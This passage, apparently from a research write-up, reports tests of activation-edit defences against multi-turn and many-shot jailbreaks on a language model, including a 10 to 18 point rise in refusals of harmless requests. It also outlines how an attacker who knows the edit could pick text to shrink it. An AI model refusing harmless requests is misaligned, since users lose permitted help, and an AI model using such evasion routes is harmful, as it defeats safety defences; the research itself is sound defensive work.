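In tests with two multi-turn attacks, these defences raised the share of attempts that Qwen3.5-4B withstood by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from an ordinary refusal vector. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. In a separate test, Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages from books between the system prompt and a jailbreak. As the passages grew, safety instructions in the system prompt became worse than no instructions, while the edits, which apply at every token, kept working. The passages contained no harmful examples, so this is encouraging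 evidence that the edits can counteract the effect of length alone.

Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers with access to the edit. The size of their activation edit depends on w·h + b, so such an attacker could look for text that keeps f_C small. An always-on edit of fixed strength doesn't have this weakness.

None of the activation edits discussed so far has been tested against a many-shot attacker who knew about it. A researcher could run this test on an open model by telling the attacker the edit's direction, layers and strength, and letting them choose the examples and how many to use, up to the full context window. The researcher would also need to check that the same edited model can still learn a harmless task from equally long prompts.
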